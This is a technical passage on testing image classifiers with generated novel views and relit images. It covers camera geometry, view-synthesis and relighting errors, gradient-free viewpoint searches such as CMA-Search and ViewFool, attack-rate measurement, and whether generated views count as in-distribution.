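The field of view *θ* and the focal length *F* are related by *F* = *W*/(2 tan(*θ*/2)), where *W* is the image width in pixels. Narrowing the view from 53 to 40 degrees means keeping the central 364 of 500 pixels and enlarging them by a factor of 1.37. Widening it requires content from outside the photograph. The rendered scenes had fields of view from 35 to 100, evidently in degrees. At 100 degrees, a square photograph taken at 53 would fill only 18% of the new picture, and a model would have to generate the other 82%.

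The training procedure in *Infinite-Homography as Robust Conditioning for Camera-Controlled Video Generation* (2025) also avoids this problem by only increasing the focal length. It enlarges and crops the video, so no unseen areas arise. Either version of the video can then serve as the input and the other as the target, which covers changes in both directions. A tester can do the same by starting from a crop that the classifier labels correctly and using the full photograph as the wider view, so that every pixel in both pictures is real.

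### Field of view and camera distance

Cropping a photograph and stepping towards the subject both make the subject larger in the frame, but they produce different pictures. An object of height or width *H* at depth *Z* covers *FH*/*Z* pixels, where *F* is the focal length in pixels. Suppose a dog 40 cm tall sits two metres from the camera, with a window one metre wide in a wall ten metres from the camera. Stepping one metre forward doubles the dog's height in the picture but widens the window by only about 11%, whereas cropping and enlarging the photograph until the dog is twice as tall also doubles the window's width.

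| Camera | Focal length (pixels) | Height of dog (pixels) | Width of window (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 500 | 100 | 50 |
| Field of view narrowed | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| One metre forward | 500 | 200 | 56 |
| 20 cm back, longer focal length | 550 | 100 | 54 |

Narrowing the field of view doubles the size of everything in the image, whereas moving the camera forward doubles the size of the dog but barely changes the window. Moving forward also changes the dog's shape in the image. If its nose is 1.9 metres from the original camera position and its ears are 2.1 metres away, the nose is magnified 11% more than the ears. Moving the camera one metre closer increases the difference to 22%, while cropping the original image leaves it at 11%.

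The last row of the table is a dolly zoom, the film technique that keeps the subject's size constant while the background grows or shrinks. *Cinematize from Unreal* (2026), which describes a system for directing virtual film cameras, gives the rule as *f*(*t*) = *f*₀ *d*(*t*)/*d*₀, where *f* is the focal length, *d* is the distance to the subject, and the subscript 0 marks starting values. *From Rays to Projections* (2026) derives the same constraint for view generators, that the ratio of focal length to subject depth has to stay constant.

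For a tester with one photograph, stepping back is easier than stepping forward, because the longer focal length crops the background to an area that the photograph already covers. Stepping back uncovers a rim of wall around the dog, but a 20 cm step makes this rim only about four pixels wide. Objects nearer than the dog may still need new content at the image border.

Moving the camera forward changes both the perspective and the subject's size in the image. If a classifier fails after such a move, testing it on a dolly zoom, which changes the perspective but keeps the subject the same size, and on a crop, which changes only the size, shows which change is enough to cause the error.

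Many newer generators are no more flexible here than the multiplane model. According to *DeltaCam* (2026), most video generators with camera control let users control only the camera's movement, while focal length, aperture, exposure, colour temperature and lens distortion depend on what the model learned from its training videos. A tester who asks such a model to move the camera forward therefore can't be sure that the focal length stayed the same. The output is hard to check because true zoom remains difficult to separate from a change of scale caused by camera movement, even with software that estimates both from video (*Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs*, 2026). *DeltaCam* adds separate controls for the lens and exposure settings.

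### Reflections, far sides and moving subjects

The model by Tucker and Snavely copies visible colours from the photograph, so a highlight on a kettle stays at the same spot on the metal when the virtual camera moves, whereas a real highlight would slide across it. Each Gaussian in SHARP also has one fixed colour.

How much this matters depends on the surface. On a polished ball with a radius of 10 cm, two metres away and lit from afar, a 5 cm camera step should move the highlight by just over a millimetre, or about 0.3 pixels. No classifier is likely to depend on a shift that small. The error can be much larger with a flat mirror. Suppose the mirror hangs two metres away and reflects a window three metres in front of it. The reflection then behaves like an object five metres from the camera, so it should shift by 5 pixels while the mirror's frame shifts by 12.5. A generator that treats the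 reflection as painted on the glass puts it 7.5 pixels out of place. Partly transparent layers could represent the mirror correctly, but only if the network recognises the reflection and assigns it to a layer behind the glass.

A photo doesn't show the far side of an object, so a method that generates a view from behind has to invent it. *Novel View Synthesis using DDIM Inversion* (2025) distinguishes synthesising a plausible view, which its method does, from reconstructing a scene. A plausible back for a clock or a cereal box may differ from the real one in the details that determine the label. Classifiers also do worse from behind when the back isn't invented. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, Leinberger (2026) rendered 3D models of ImageNet objects and tested, among others, DINOv2-L, a large vision model that learned from images without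 labels. It classified 43.8% of the objects correctly from the front and 28.1% from behind. If the back is also invented, it is impossible to tell how much of such a drop comes from the angle and how much from the invented details.

Long camera paths add errors. Singh, Badola and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Camera-Controlled Novel View Synthesis at Inference Time*, studied a 60-degree orbit around the contents of a single photograph. The geometric error grew steadily with the angle the diffusion model had to cover in one pass. When the model covered the whole orbit at once, it lost the geometry and tended to freeze the camera. Splitting the orbit into shorter passes reduced the error. *ConfCtrl* (2026) reports that diffusion models starting from two photographs also often depart from the requested path. A misplaced camera is a serious fault in a classifier test, because the tester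 would record the classifier's error at the wrong distance from the original viewpoint.

The multiplane model's output shows the same instant from another position, as a second camera fired at the same moment would. For a running dog, this is a valid picture, but someone taking two photographs by hand would take them about a second apart, and the dog's legs would have moved. Even with a fixed camera, Wang and colleagues had to mark wind-blown leaves and drifting clouds by hand so that other researchers could exclude them from comparisons. A test with generated views therefore covers the differences between two snapshots that come from the camera, but not those that come from the subject.

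### Changing the light

Some lighting changes are easy to generate. If all the light in a scene becomes brighter or redder by the same factor, the tester can undo the brightness curve that the camera applied when saving the image, then multiply each colour channel by a constant. Only areas that were already pure white or black come out wrong.

Changing the light's direction is much harder to simulate because the brightness of a pixel depends on both the surface and the light. For matt surfaces, it is the albedo (the share of light that the surface reflects) times the shading (the amount of light that arrives). A brightness of 0.3 could be pale fur in shade (0.6 × 0.5) or dark fur in full light (0.3 × 1). If a new lamp adds 0.5 to the shading, the pale fur brightens to 0.6 but the dark fur only to 0.45, so a relighting model has to infer which it is. It also has to remove the old shadows and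 highlights, estimate the shape of every surface and cast new shadows. *Learning Latent Proxies for Controllable Single-Image Relighting* (2026) calls the problem highly under-constrained, since a small change in the light can greatly alter shading, shadows and highlights while shape and material remain unobserved.

PLRS, introduced in *Per-Light Reshading Learned from Single Images* (Chen, Lazebnik and Forsyth, 2026), is the most controllable recent system. It separates a photograph of a room into albedo and shading, and splits the shading into one layer for each visible lamp and window. The relit image is the albedo times the sum of the edited layers. A physical model computes each lamp's direct light, which weakens with the square of the distance. PLRS models bounced light more simply, as *ρ* + *ρ*² + … = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) times the direct light, where *ρ* is the average share of light that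 surfaces reflect. The network predicts *ρ* between 0.3 and 0.5, so bounced light contributes 43% to 100% as much as direct light.

PLRS learned to split a room's shading among its light sources from 83,000 ordinary bedroom photographs, none of which showed the same room under two lightings. Training only required the parts to add up to the total shading, but a lamp can brighten only the surfaces it reaches, and this constraint determines most of the split. Decomposing a photograph takes about two seconds and each edit takes about 0.1 milliseconds, so a search could try thousands of lighting settings per second.

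But few ImageNet photographs meet PLRS's requirements. If no lamp or window in the picture is giving light, as in a close-up of a hamster lit from outside the frame, PLRS predicts a single shading layer for the whole scene, so the user can't edit each light separately.

General image editors can apply a written instruction, such as "switch on the lamp", to any photograph, but they redraw the whole picture. On real pairs of photographs from 19 indoor scenes, Chen, Lazebnik and Forsyth found that the editor Qwen-Image-Edit invented, removed or replaced a light fixture in 73% of cases. ScribbleLight, a relighting model that follows the user's scribbles, altered fixtures in 30%. PLRS altered none, because its edits change only the shading. ImageNet has categories for table lamps and lampshades, so an editor that replaces a lamp may change the correct label.

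The best editors get much of the physics right. For *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026) photographed 1,000 pairs of indoor scenes with a bare bulb on a stand switched on and off, then tested six editors on producing one state from the other. Their main score measures the difference between the bulb's real and generated effect across the image, relative to how much that effect typically varies from place to place. It ignores differences in exposure and in the bulb's colour. For switching the bulb on, Google's Nano Banana Pro had the lowest average error, 0.81, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 the highest, 2.34, excluding the worst fifth of each editor's images. Errors grew where less of the bulb's light arrived, and no editor correctly handled a glass cabinet full of glasses. When switching the bulb off, some editors mishandled shadows cast by other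 lights.

An image editor can only preserve the existing light if it can infer where that light comes from. In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) tested this by having 16 image models paint matt grey spheres into photographs of rooms lit by a flash from a known direction. They could then compare the light direction implied by each sphere's shading with the true one. The median error ranged from 11 degrees for the best model to 35 for the worst. For light from above and behind the sphere, it was about 42 degrees even without the three worst models. The best model dates from November 2024, and accuracy did not clearly improve over the four years of releases in the test.

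Relighting is less accurate outdoors. Wang and colleagues photographed 30 scenes under five to seven natural lightings each and recorded the incoming light with a panoramic camera. They gave relighting models one photograph of a scene and the light measured for another. DiffusionRenderer, the better of two diffusion models, scored 22.8 dB, a typical error of 7% of the brightness range, even after overall brightness was matched. The other, RGB↔X, scored 15.9 dB, or 16%. Both failed to reproduce sharp, complex shadows. Further training on 22 of the scenes raised DiffusionRenderer's score on five others by 2.7 dB, so part of the error comes from the models' original training on computer-generated scenes. For small camera movements, the best view generators make about half DiffusionRenderer's error, although they were tested on indoor scenes, which are easier.

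*Light-X* (2025) combines camera and light control in one video model. On a set of phone videos, its new views scored 15.6 dB, slightly above the 14.6 dB of a model with camera control alone. Adding light control apparently did not make the views worse, but both scores are too low for a test that depends on fine surface detail.

Checking relit pictures is also difficult. *UniLumos* (2025) lists overexposed highlights, misaligned shadows and wrong occlusions as common faults of diffusion relighters, and a viewer may miss some of them. Studies cited by Giroux and colleagues suggest that people notice inconsistent light in real scenes only when its direction is off by at least 30 to 40 degrees. Automatic judges also make mistakes. When Küchler and colleagues showed two vision-language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, real photographs next to versions edited by Flux 2 Max, the models picked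 the real one as more realistic in only 25% and 28% of cases. LPIPS is not a safe substitute, because in the tests of PLRS it rated the unedited photograph closer to the target than most edits. For testing the effect of lighting, photographs of the same scene under two real lightings are currently more reliable than relit ones.

### Camera stability and light

A classifier that keeps its label through a thousand generated views of a hamster has been tested only under the lighting in the original photograph. The tester cannot infer that it would also be stable under different lighting, because a network can cope well with one kind of change and badly with the other. Moving the camera shifts edges in the image but leaves the brightness of each surface almost unchanged, while new lighting alters brightness, shadows and highlights without moving the outlines of objects.

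Experiments on rendered objects support this caution. Of the seven networks that Madan and colleagues tested, the one with the fewest errors under camera changes ranked third under lighting changes, although the same three networks did worst in both tests. Leinberger compared five viewpoints and six light settings, with 160 images for each. From the best viewpoint to the worst, DINOv2-L lost 59% of its correct answers and ResNet-50 lost 90%. From the best light to the worst, DINOv2-L lost 9% (seven images) and ResNet-50 lost 53%. A network's loss from changed viewpoint was thus a poor guide to its loss from changed light. The viewpoints were far apart, including one from above. The lights differed in colour and brightness but not in direction, so the comparison does not show how either network would respond to new shadows, such as those from a lamp on the other side of the room.

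## Searching nearby viewpoints for a misclassification

A view generator can produce any number of views near one photograph, so the tester has to choose which ones to show the classifier. The tester can draw small camera movements at random to estimate how often the classifier fails, or check whether it fails anywhere nearby by searching for the view on which it does worst.

### Random views and the worst view

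If a tester randomly samples 300 camera movements of up to 4 cm in each direction and six produce wrong labels, the estimated failure rate near that photograph is 2%. The worst-case question is whether any movement within that range produces a wrong label. The attack rate is the share of correctly classified starting images for which a search finds such a movement.

The failure rate on random views and the attack rate can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose classifier A mislabels one nearby view in a thousand around every photograph, while classifier B mislabels half the views around one photograph in twenty and none around the others. On random views, A fails 0.1% of the time and B 2.5%, so A is better for someone who takes ordinary snapshots. But a thorough search gives A an attack rate of 100% and B one of 5%.

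The two measures also differ widely for two-dimensional changes to an image. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) reports that accuracy is significantly higher under a random rotation and shift than under the worst one in the allowed range. In an intermediate method called worst-of-*k*, the tester draws *k* random changes and keeps the one the classifier handles worst. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) points out that raising *k* moves this method gradually from a random choice towards grid search, which tries every combination of evenly spaced values.

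### Why the search does without gradients

An attacker who adds pixel noise usually follows the gradient, the direction of change that most quickly lowers the probability of the correct label. This works less well for camera movements. In *Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent*, Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter searched over camera and light settings for rendered traffic signs. They explain that a small turn can expose some background and abruptly change those pixels. The probability then jumps, and a gradient measured on one side of the jump can't be used to predict the other. Madan and colleagues also tried gradient descent through a renderer, with poor results, but they attribute these to the small number of adjustable parameters.

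Venkatesh and colleagues found more errors with the same number of evaluations when they added a few gradient steps to an evolutionary search. But the gradient-free version needs only the classifier's output, so it also works on a commercial classifier whose internals the tester can't see.

### CMA-Search step by step

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, is a general search method that Nikolaus Hansen explains in the tutorial *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016). It draws candidates from a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, and reshapes that Gaussian towards the candidates that did best. The Gaussian has a mean *m*, where it is centred, and a covariance matrix *C*, which describes how far it spreads in each direction and whether it is slanted. AdvDreamer uses CMA-ES too. CMA-Search applies it to one correctly classified image as follows:

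1. Put the mean *m* at the original camera and give *C* the same spread in every direction.
2. Draw a set of new camera settings, called offspring, from the Gaussian.
3. Generate the view for each offspring and run the classifier on it.
4. If a label is wrong, stop and return that camera setting.
5. Otherwise, sort the views by the probability the classifier gives to its label and keep those with the lowest.
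6. Move *m* towards the kept views, reshape *C* to match the directions in which they lie, and return to step 2.
7. Give up after 15 rounds, or generations.

Step 5 is meant to sort by the probability of the true class, but the printed algorithm uses the probability of the predicted class. This makes no difference, because the search reaches step 5 only when every predicted label is still correct.

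According to the online documentation for CMA-ES, the method uses only the ranking of the candidates, except when it decides whether to stop. Replacing the probability with its logarithm would therefore lead to the same search. Searching is harder when the classifier returns only a label, because all correctly labelled views tie and the ranking gives the search no direction. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* adapts CMA-ES to attacks that use only labels, but for pixel noise rather than camera movement.

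Madan and colleagues ran the search with pycma, a Python library for CMA-ES. Tessl's *core optimization*, a guide to the library, gives the default number of candidates per generation as 4 + ⌊3 ln *N*⌋ for *N* parameters. This is seven candidates for the three offsets of a photograph and ten for the ten camera parameters of a rendered scene. At seven candidates per generation, 15 generations test at most 105 views per photograph.

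### One generation by hand

All the numbers in this example are invented. A photograph shows a macaque two metres from the camera, and the classifier gives "macaque" a probability of 0.80. The search starts at the offset (0, 0, 0) with a standard deviation of 2 cm in each direction and draws seven offspring.

| View | Right (cm) | Up (cm) | Forward (cm) | Probability of "macaque" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
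| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 4 | −2 | 1 | 0.46 |

In view 7, "baboon" is close behind at 0.41, but "macaque" still comes first in all seven views, so the search continues. With seven offspring, CMA-ES normally keeps the best three and weights them by roughly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Here these are views 7, 3 and 5, and the new mean is

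*m* = 0.6 (4, −2, 1) + 0.3 (3, −1, 2) + 0.1 (2, 1, 3) = (3.5, −1.4, 1.5)

The new covariance matrix is a mixture of the old one and the spread of the kept views:

*C*ₙₑᵥ = (1 − *c*) *C* + *c* Σᵢ *w*ᵢ **d**ᵢ**d**ᵢᵀ

Here **d**ᵢ is the step from the old mean to kept view *i*, *w*ᵢ is its weight, and *c* is a learning rate, set to 0.2 for this example. In the left-right direction, the old variance is 2² = 4. The kept views contribute 0.6 × 16 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 12.7, so the new variance is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12.7 = 5.74, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.4 cm. In the other two directions, the standard deviation shrinks slightly to 1.9 cm. The entry that links right and up is −1.1, so offspring that land further to the right will also tend to land lower. The Gaussian has begun to stretch along the line on which the classifier was losing confidence. (The full algorithm also adjusts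 the overall step size and takes account of the direction of earlier moves.)

The search samples the next seven offspring around (3.5, −1.4, 1.5). Suppose one of them is (6, −3, 2) and the classifier labels the image from that viewpoint "baboon". The search stops and returns a movement of √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7 cm.

CMA-Search returns the first error it finds, not the nearest one, so there may be another error closer to the original camera. The tester can try the halfway point, (3, −1.5, 1), and keep halving the remaining interval, using one more view each time, for as long as it seems worthwhile.

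### Limiting the search region

A Gaussian is unbounded, and its mean can move further from the starting viewpoint with every generation. Madan and colleagues write that their constraints keep the errors in-distribution, but their published algorithm has no step that rejects offspring for being too far away. The limit may instead be in their public code, which includes modified copies of both pycma and the multiplane model.

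The experiments must also have started with a much smaller spread than the printed one. The algorithm sets *C* to the identity matrix, which means a standard deviation of one unit in each direction and an average first step of about 1.6 units for the camera's position. In the four pairs of rendered views for which the preprint gives coordinates, the camera moved only 0.07 to 0.40 units. pycma takes the starting spread as a separate setting, and anyone who repeats the test from the printed algorithm has to choose both that spread and the limit.

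For photographs, the natural unit for the limit is scene depth. Let *Z* be the generator's estimate of the distance to the nearest surface in the picture. The camera may then move up to *κZ* sideways and up to *κZ* vertically, where *κ* is a small number. By the parallax formula, nothing in the image shifts by more than *Fκ* pixels horizontally or vertically. The unknown scale of a single photograph does not matter, because if the generator makes every distance three times too large, the permitted step is also three times too large and the picture stays the same.

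A sideways step uncovers a strip at most *Fκ* pixels wide, so the tester can choose *κ* based on the widest strip the generator fills convincingly. If that width is 10 pixels and *F* = 500, then *κ* = 10/500 = 0.02, which is a step of 4 cm when the nearest surface is two metres away. The multiplane model fills only a few pixels, so a *κ* of 0.01 or less is safer with it. Forward steps can be somewhat longer. A forward step of 0.05*Z* moves a point on the nearest surface from 200 to 210.5 pixels from the image centre, which is about the shift that the sideways limit allows.

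The limit on sideways camera movement should be based on the distance to the nearest surface rather than to the subject. If a twig half a metre from the camera hangs in front of a bird two metres away, moving the camera sideways uncovers the widest strip of background next to the twig, so the limit falls from 4 cm to 1 cm.

Users can set such a limit in pycma by entering a lower and an upper bound for each parameter. Bounds are off by default, as the option list in SCM's *CMA-ES* shows. The recommended starting standard deviation is about a quarter of the width of the search region. For a region from −4 to 4 cm, this gives the 2 cm used in the worked example. This limit would have excluded the view at (6, −3, 2), so the search would have either found an error closer to the original camera or ended without one.

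### The ImageNet experiment

For photographs, CMA-Search adjusted the three offsets of the multiplane model. Madan and colleagues started from ImageNet photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, and the search found misclassified views for both an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 and CLIP. The preprint's main figure shows four pairs, including the macaque labelled as a baboon and the tractor labelled as a lawn mower. The further examples in the supplement are all CLIP's errors.

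On ImageNet photographs, the multiplane model sometimes produced a blurred picture instead of a proper new view. Madan and colleagues left these pictures out of the results. That is reasonable for a figure illustrating errors caused by perspective, but it would complicate calculating an attack rate from the experiment. Blur tends to lower the probability of the correct label, so a search for low probabilities will tend to favour blurred views. Suppose that 100 searches end in 40 sharp misclassified views, 20 blurred views and 40 failures. The attack rate is 40% if the blurred cases count as failed searches, 50% if the tester drops those photographs, and 60% if they count as errors. Rejecting blurred views during the search and letting it continue seems best, because each search then ends in either a sharp misclassified view or a failure.

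The preprint does not report an attack rate for ImageNet, how many photographs the search started from, how many blurred pictures Madan and colleagues discarded, or how far the camera moved. The abstract of the journal version gives no rate for natural images either. The published pairs show that the search can find misclassified views near some photographs, but such views could exist near half of all ImageNet photographs or near one in a thousand.

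A tester could now fill this gap with little compute. Searching the viewpoints near each of 200 photographs, with at most 105 views per photograph, requires no more than 21,000 views. SHARP could generate them on an A100 in less than 11 minutes, not counting the time to run the classifier.

### ViewFool and distributions of bad viewpoints

CMA-Search returns a single camera position. Nobody can put a real camera back in exactly that place, and the error might depend on a rendering fault that occurs only there. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, therefore searched for a whole distribution of viewpoints from which a classifier fails. They fitted a NeRF to each object and described the camera by six numbers, three for rotation and three for translation. Their method looks for the distribution *p* over these numbers that maximises

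E[*L*(*v*)] + *β H*(*p*)

Here *v* is a viewpoint drawn from *p*, and *L*(*v*) is the classifier's loss on the view from *v*, which is high when the classifier gives the true label a low probability. *H* is the entropy of *p*, which measures how widely *p* spreads, and *β* sets the weight of the entropy.

Without the entropy term, the best solution would put all the probability on the viewpoint with the highest loss, since an average can never exceed the maximum. The entropy term favors a wider region, even if its average loss is slightly lower. Dong and colleagues set *β* to 0.01. Making a Gaussian ten times as wide in all six dimensions raises its entropy by 6 ln 10 ≈ 13.8, which, multiplied by *β*, offsets a drop of 0.138 in average loss. A broad region with an average loss of 2.9 would therefore score higher than one a tenth as wide in every dimension with an average of 3.0.

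ViewFool also explicitly limits the range of viewpoints, which CMA-Search as printed does not. It draws a vector *u* from a Gaussian and converts it into a viewpoint with *v* = *a* tanh(*u*) + *b*. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, *v* stays within a distance *a* of the midpoint *b*. Dong and colleagues chose ranges wide enough for the camera to go all the way round the object, so most of their viewpoints are not near a starting photograph. To test only nearby views, a tester could set *b* to the original camera's viewpoint and *a* to the depth-based limit *κZ* for translations and a few degrees for rotations.

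A NeRF renderer is differentiable, so in principle the computer can calculate how the loss changes with the viewpoint by working backwards through the rendering. This requires keeping the intermediate results for every pixel in memory at once. A 400 × 400 pixel image with 128 sample points along each ray has about 20 million sample points, and Dong and colleagues found that the calculation took more than 300 GB of GPU memory.

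They avoided the problem by estimating the gradient from samples. If *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the Gaussian for *u*, then

∇E[*L*] = E[*L* ∇ log *N*(*u*; *m*, *s*²)]

The gradients are taken with respect to *m* and *s*, and the gradient of the Gaussian's density *N* has a simple formula, so the renderer and the classifier only have to run forwards. The gradient for the mean is estimated by averaging *L* × *ε*/*s* over the samples, where *ε* is a sample's signed distance from the mean in standard deviations. For example, suppose *s* = 1 and there are two samples, one a standard deviation to the right of the mean with a loss of 2.0 and one equally far to the left with a loss of 0.5. The average is (2.0 × 1 − 0.5 × 1)/2 = 0.75, which is positive, so the mean moves to the right. In the same way, the Gaussian widens when high losses lie far from the mean and narrows when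 they lie close to it.

Dong and colleagues rendered 50 views for each of 100 updates, or 5,000 per object. When they allowed only translations, a ResNet-50 misclassified about 55% of the views drawn from the learned distribution, compared with 38% for random search.

ViewFool and CMA-Search both move a Gaussian towards views on which the classifier does badly. But ViewFool weights each view by its loss rather than its rank, and its Gaussian has a separate width for each parameter and cannot represent correlations between them. If a classifier fails only when the camera moves right and down together, CMA-Search can stretch its Gaussian along that diagonal, while ViewFool has to cover it with a wider distribution.

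### Search budget and attack rate

Looking at more views can only raise the attack rate. A search that has already found an error near a photograph keeps it, and one that has found nothing gets another chance with each new view. For random search, the effect is easy to calculate. If a share *p* of the nearby views is misclassified, the probability of finding at least one of them in *n* independent draws is

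1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The attack rate over a set of photographs is the average of this expression. In an invented example, the classifier mislabels none of the nearby views for 60% of the photographs, 1% of the views for another 20%, and 10% of the views for the remaining 20%.

| Random views per photograph | Average share of views misclassified | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 15% |
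| 100 | 2.2% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 40% |

Every row uses the same classifier. As more views are tried, its attack rate rises towards the share of photographs that have any misclassified view nearby, while its failure rate on random views stays the same. An attack rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of views tried, and comparing two classifiers fairly requires using the same number for both.

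Venkatesh and colleagues measured how the search method and the number of settings tried affect a classifier's accuracy on rendered scenes of 56 traffic signs. The classifier was 95% accurate on ordinary test scenes. They searched over seven camera and light parameters, each within 20% of its full range. With 225 random settings per scene, accuracy under attack fell to 60%. CMA-ES, which also tried 225 settings per scene in 25 generations of nine, lowered it to 53%. A grid with four values per parameter, or 4⁷ = 16,384 settings, lowered it to 35%. CMA-ES had only a modest advantage over random search, which may amount to about four signs, as the test set came from one scene per sign. Going from 225 settings to more than 16,000 lowered accuracy much more than switching from random search to CMA-ES did.

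The number of adjustable parameters also affects the attack rate. When Venkatesh and colleagues added ten parameters for light colour and surface material, the same number of random settings, 225, lowered accuracy to 38% instead of 60%. Attack rates from varying the ten camera parameters of a rendered scene are therefore not comparable with rates from varying the three offsets of a photograph, even when both searches try the same number of settings.

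The growth has a limit. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) describes a grid search over flat rotations and shifts, which also have three parameters. Refining the grid to 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly. Once the grid spacing is smaller than most of the regions where the classifier fails, extra points mostly land in regions the search has already found.

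CMA-Search probably stops well before that point. With three parameters and seven offspring, pycma allows up to 780 generations by default, while Madan and colleagues allow 15. Their attack rates are therefore lower bounds on the share of images with an error nearby. A single run can also settle on a viewpoint where the probability is low but the label is still correct. Restarting from a fresh Gaussian helps, but it requires more views. The CMA-ES documentation gives an example of such restarts on a test function with many local minima, where the number of offspring doubles with each run, from 10 to 1,280.

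An unsuccessful search does not prove that no errors exist nearby. If 300 random views all get the correct label, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the allowed views are misclassified (for *n* views, the bound is about 3/*n*). An unsuccessful run of CMA-Search does not support even this bound, because its views are not independent random draws.

When the tester varies only three camera offsets for a photograph, a fast generator makes grid search practical again. Eleven values per offset give 1,331 views, which SHARP could render in about 5 to 30 seconds. These views provide an estimate of the failure rate, the nearest error on the grid and a map of where the errors lie, none of which CMA-Search provides. If each offset ranges 4 cm either way, neighbouring grid points are 0.8 cm apart, and moving the camera from one to the next shifts an object two metres away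 by two pixels when *F* = 500. The grid could miss an error confined to a region smaller than this spacing. CMA-ES is the better choice when the tester also turns the camera or changes the field of view, because eleven values for each of six parameters would require 1.8 million views.

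## Whether the generated views are in-distribution

A misclassified view shows that a classifier fails on ordinary pictures only if the view is in-distribution. Nobody has a formula for ImageNet's distribution, so for photographs, the claim that a view is in-distribution rests on an informal argument about where people stand when they take pictures. Madan and colleagues could set the distribution themselves for rendered scenes, which provide most of their evidence.

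### The step to the left

Someone photographing a macaque from two metres away chooses the spot loosely and could as easily stand 5 cm further left. Other photographers choose their spots just as loosely, so moving every camera 5 cm to the left would leave the collection of all their photographs nearly the same. The view from 5 cm to the left is therefore about as ordinary as the original photograph.

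Let *t* be the sideways distance from photographers' favorite spot for a scene, *q*(*t*) the density of photographers at *t*, and *a*(*t*) the probability that a picture taken from *t* ends up in the training set. The density of training pictures from *t* is then proportional to *q*(*t*)*a*(*t*), and the argument holds only if this product changes little over the length of the step.

Whether a view from a slightly shifted camera is in-distribution depends on how much photographers vary their position. If *q* is a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, a position at distance *t* from the favourite spot is exp(−*t*²/(2*s*²)) times as common as the favourite spot. With *s* = 20 cm, which seems reasonable for a snapshot of a monkey, a 5 cm step gives a factor of 0.97. With *s* = 2 cm, as for a wall clock carefully lined up in the viewfinder, the same step gives 0.04. These values of *s* are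 guesses, and we can't get better ones from ImageNet because it generally has only one photograph of each scene.

A view can also be possible under the distribution but unlikely. ImageNet has about 1,200 training photographs per category. If one tractor photograph in 10,000 shows the tractor from ground level, there is an 89% chance that the training set contains no such picture. Where the photographer argument works, it shows that the new view is about as common as the original, so a view generated near a rare one is about equally rare.

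### Framing and selection

*Corner Cases* (2025) points out that people tend to centre their subject when they take a picture, and the standard way of testing ImageNet classifiers relies on this habit by cropping each picture to its centre. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) describes ImageNet as extremely biased in the position and size of objects. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes by hand in the Tibetan terrier category and found that almost every picture was a centred close-up of the face.

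A sideways step moves the subject off-centre, though only by 12.5 of 500 pixels in the earlier example of a 5 cm step. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) gives some reason to think that ImageNet classifiers tolerate this. It compared accuracy when zooming in on nine parts of each image. On ImageNet, accuracy was only one to five points higher at the centre than at the worst off-centre position. The gap was 23 to 25 points on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-A, which is a set of difficult photographs. The comparison shows where the useful detail lies, so it is only indirect evidence of how photographers frame their subjects. A tester who worries about framing can turn the virtual camera back towards the subject after each step.

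The rarity of the starting photograph may matter more. Azulay and Weiss scored the typicality of 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs by how closely each one's ResNet-50 features matched those of the ten most similar training images. They then shifted each photograph by one pixel. The networks almost never changed their label for the most typical photographs, but they changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, such as a dog seen from far away among other objects.

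The atypical pictures in that experiment were real photographs from ImageNet's validation set, so they were literally in-distribution, but the networks were still unstable on them. If a search finds an error in a view close to such a photograph, the error may have little to do with perspective, since a one-pixel shift might have been enough to cause it. Testers should therefore report how typical their starting photographs are, or at least avoid choosing atypical ones.

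Pictures are also selected before they reach the training set. Photographers delete their failures, and ImageNet's makers searched the web for category names and kept pictures in which paid workers recognised the object. The probability *a*(*t*) that a picture is kept is therefore lower when a twig crosses a bird's face or the picture's border cuts off half of a flute. Moving the camera 5 cm in a random direction rarely blocks or crops the object like this. CLIP's captioned pictures were selected differently.

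### Generator faults and the effect of searching

The photographer argument concerns the picture a real camera would have taken from the new position, which a generated view only approximates. The generated view may contain softened texture, repeated edges or an invented strip of wall, and no camera produces exactly these faults. Strictly speaking, then, no generated view comes from the distribution of photographs, and the practical question is whether the differences affect the label. Dong and colleagues take this possibility seriously and describe the difference between a NeRF rendering and the real object as a kind of adversarial noise.

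A search makes the problem worse because it selects the views on which the classifier does badly. Suppose 1% of generated views contain a serious artefact, and the classifier mislabels half of those and 0.5% of the clean views. If the views are chosen at random, about half of all errors come from views with artefacts (0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0050, against 0.99 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0050), although 99% of the views are clean. Views with artefacts would make up a larger share of the errors found by a search, for the same reason that a search favours blurred pictures.

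The same reasoning applies to framing. If moving the camera in one direction puts a branch in front of the macaque's face, the search is likely to find that view. A set of generated views can therefore be very close to ordinary photographs on average while the misclassified ones are quite unusual.

### What the studies claim for their views

Madan and colleagues concede that their ImageNet results are "only approximately in-distribution" and that they cannot be entirely sure the images their search found belong to the distribution. They cite this uncertainty as one reason they also used rendered scenes. The abstract of the journal version omits the qualification and states that the findings extend to natural images.

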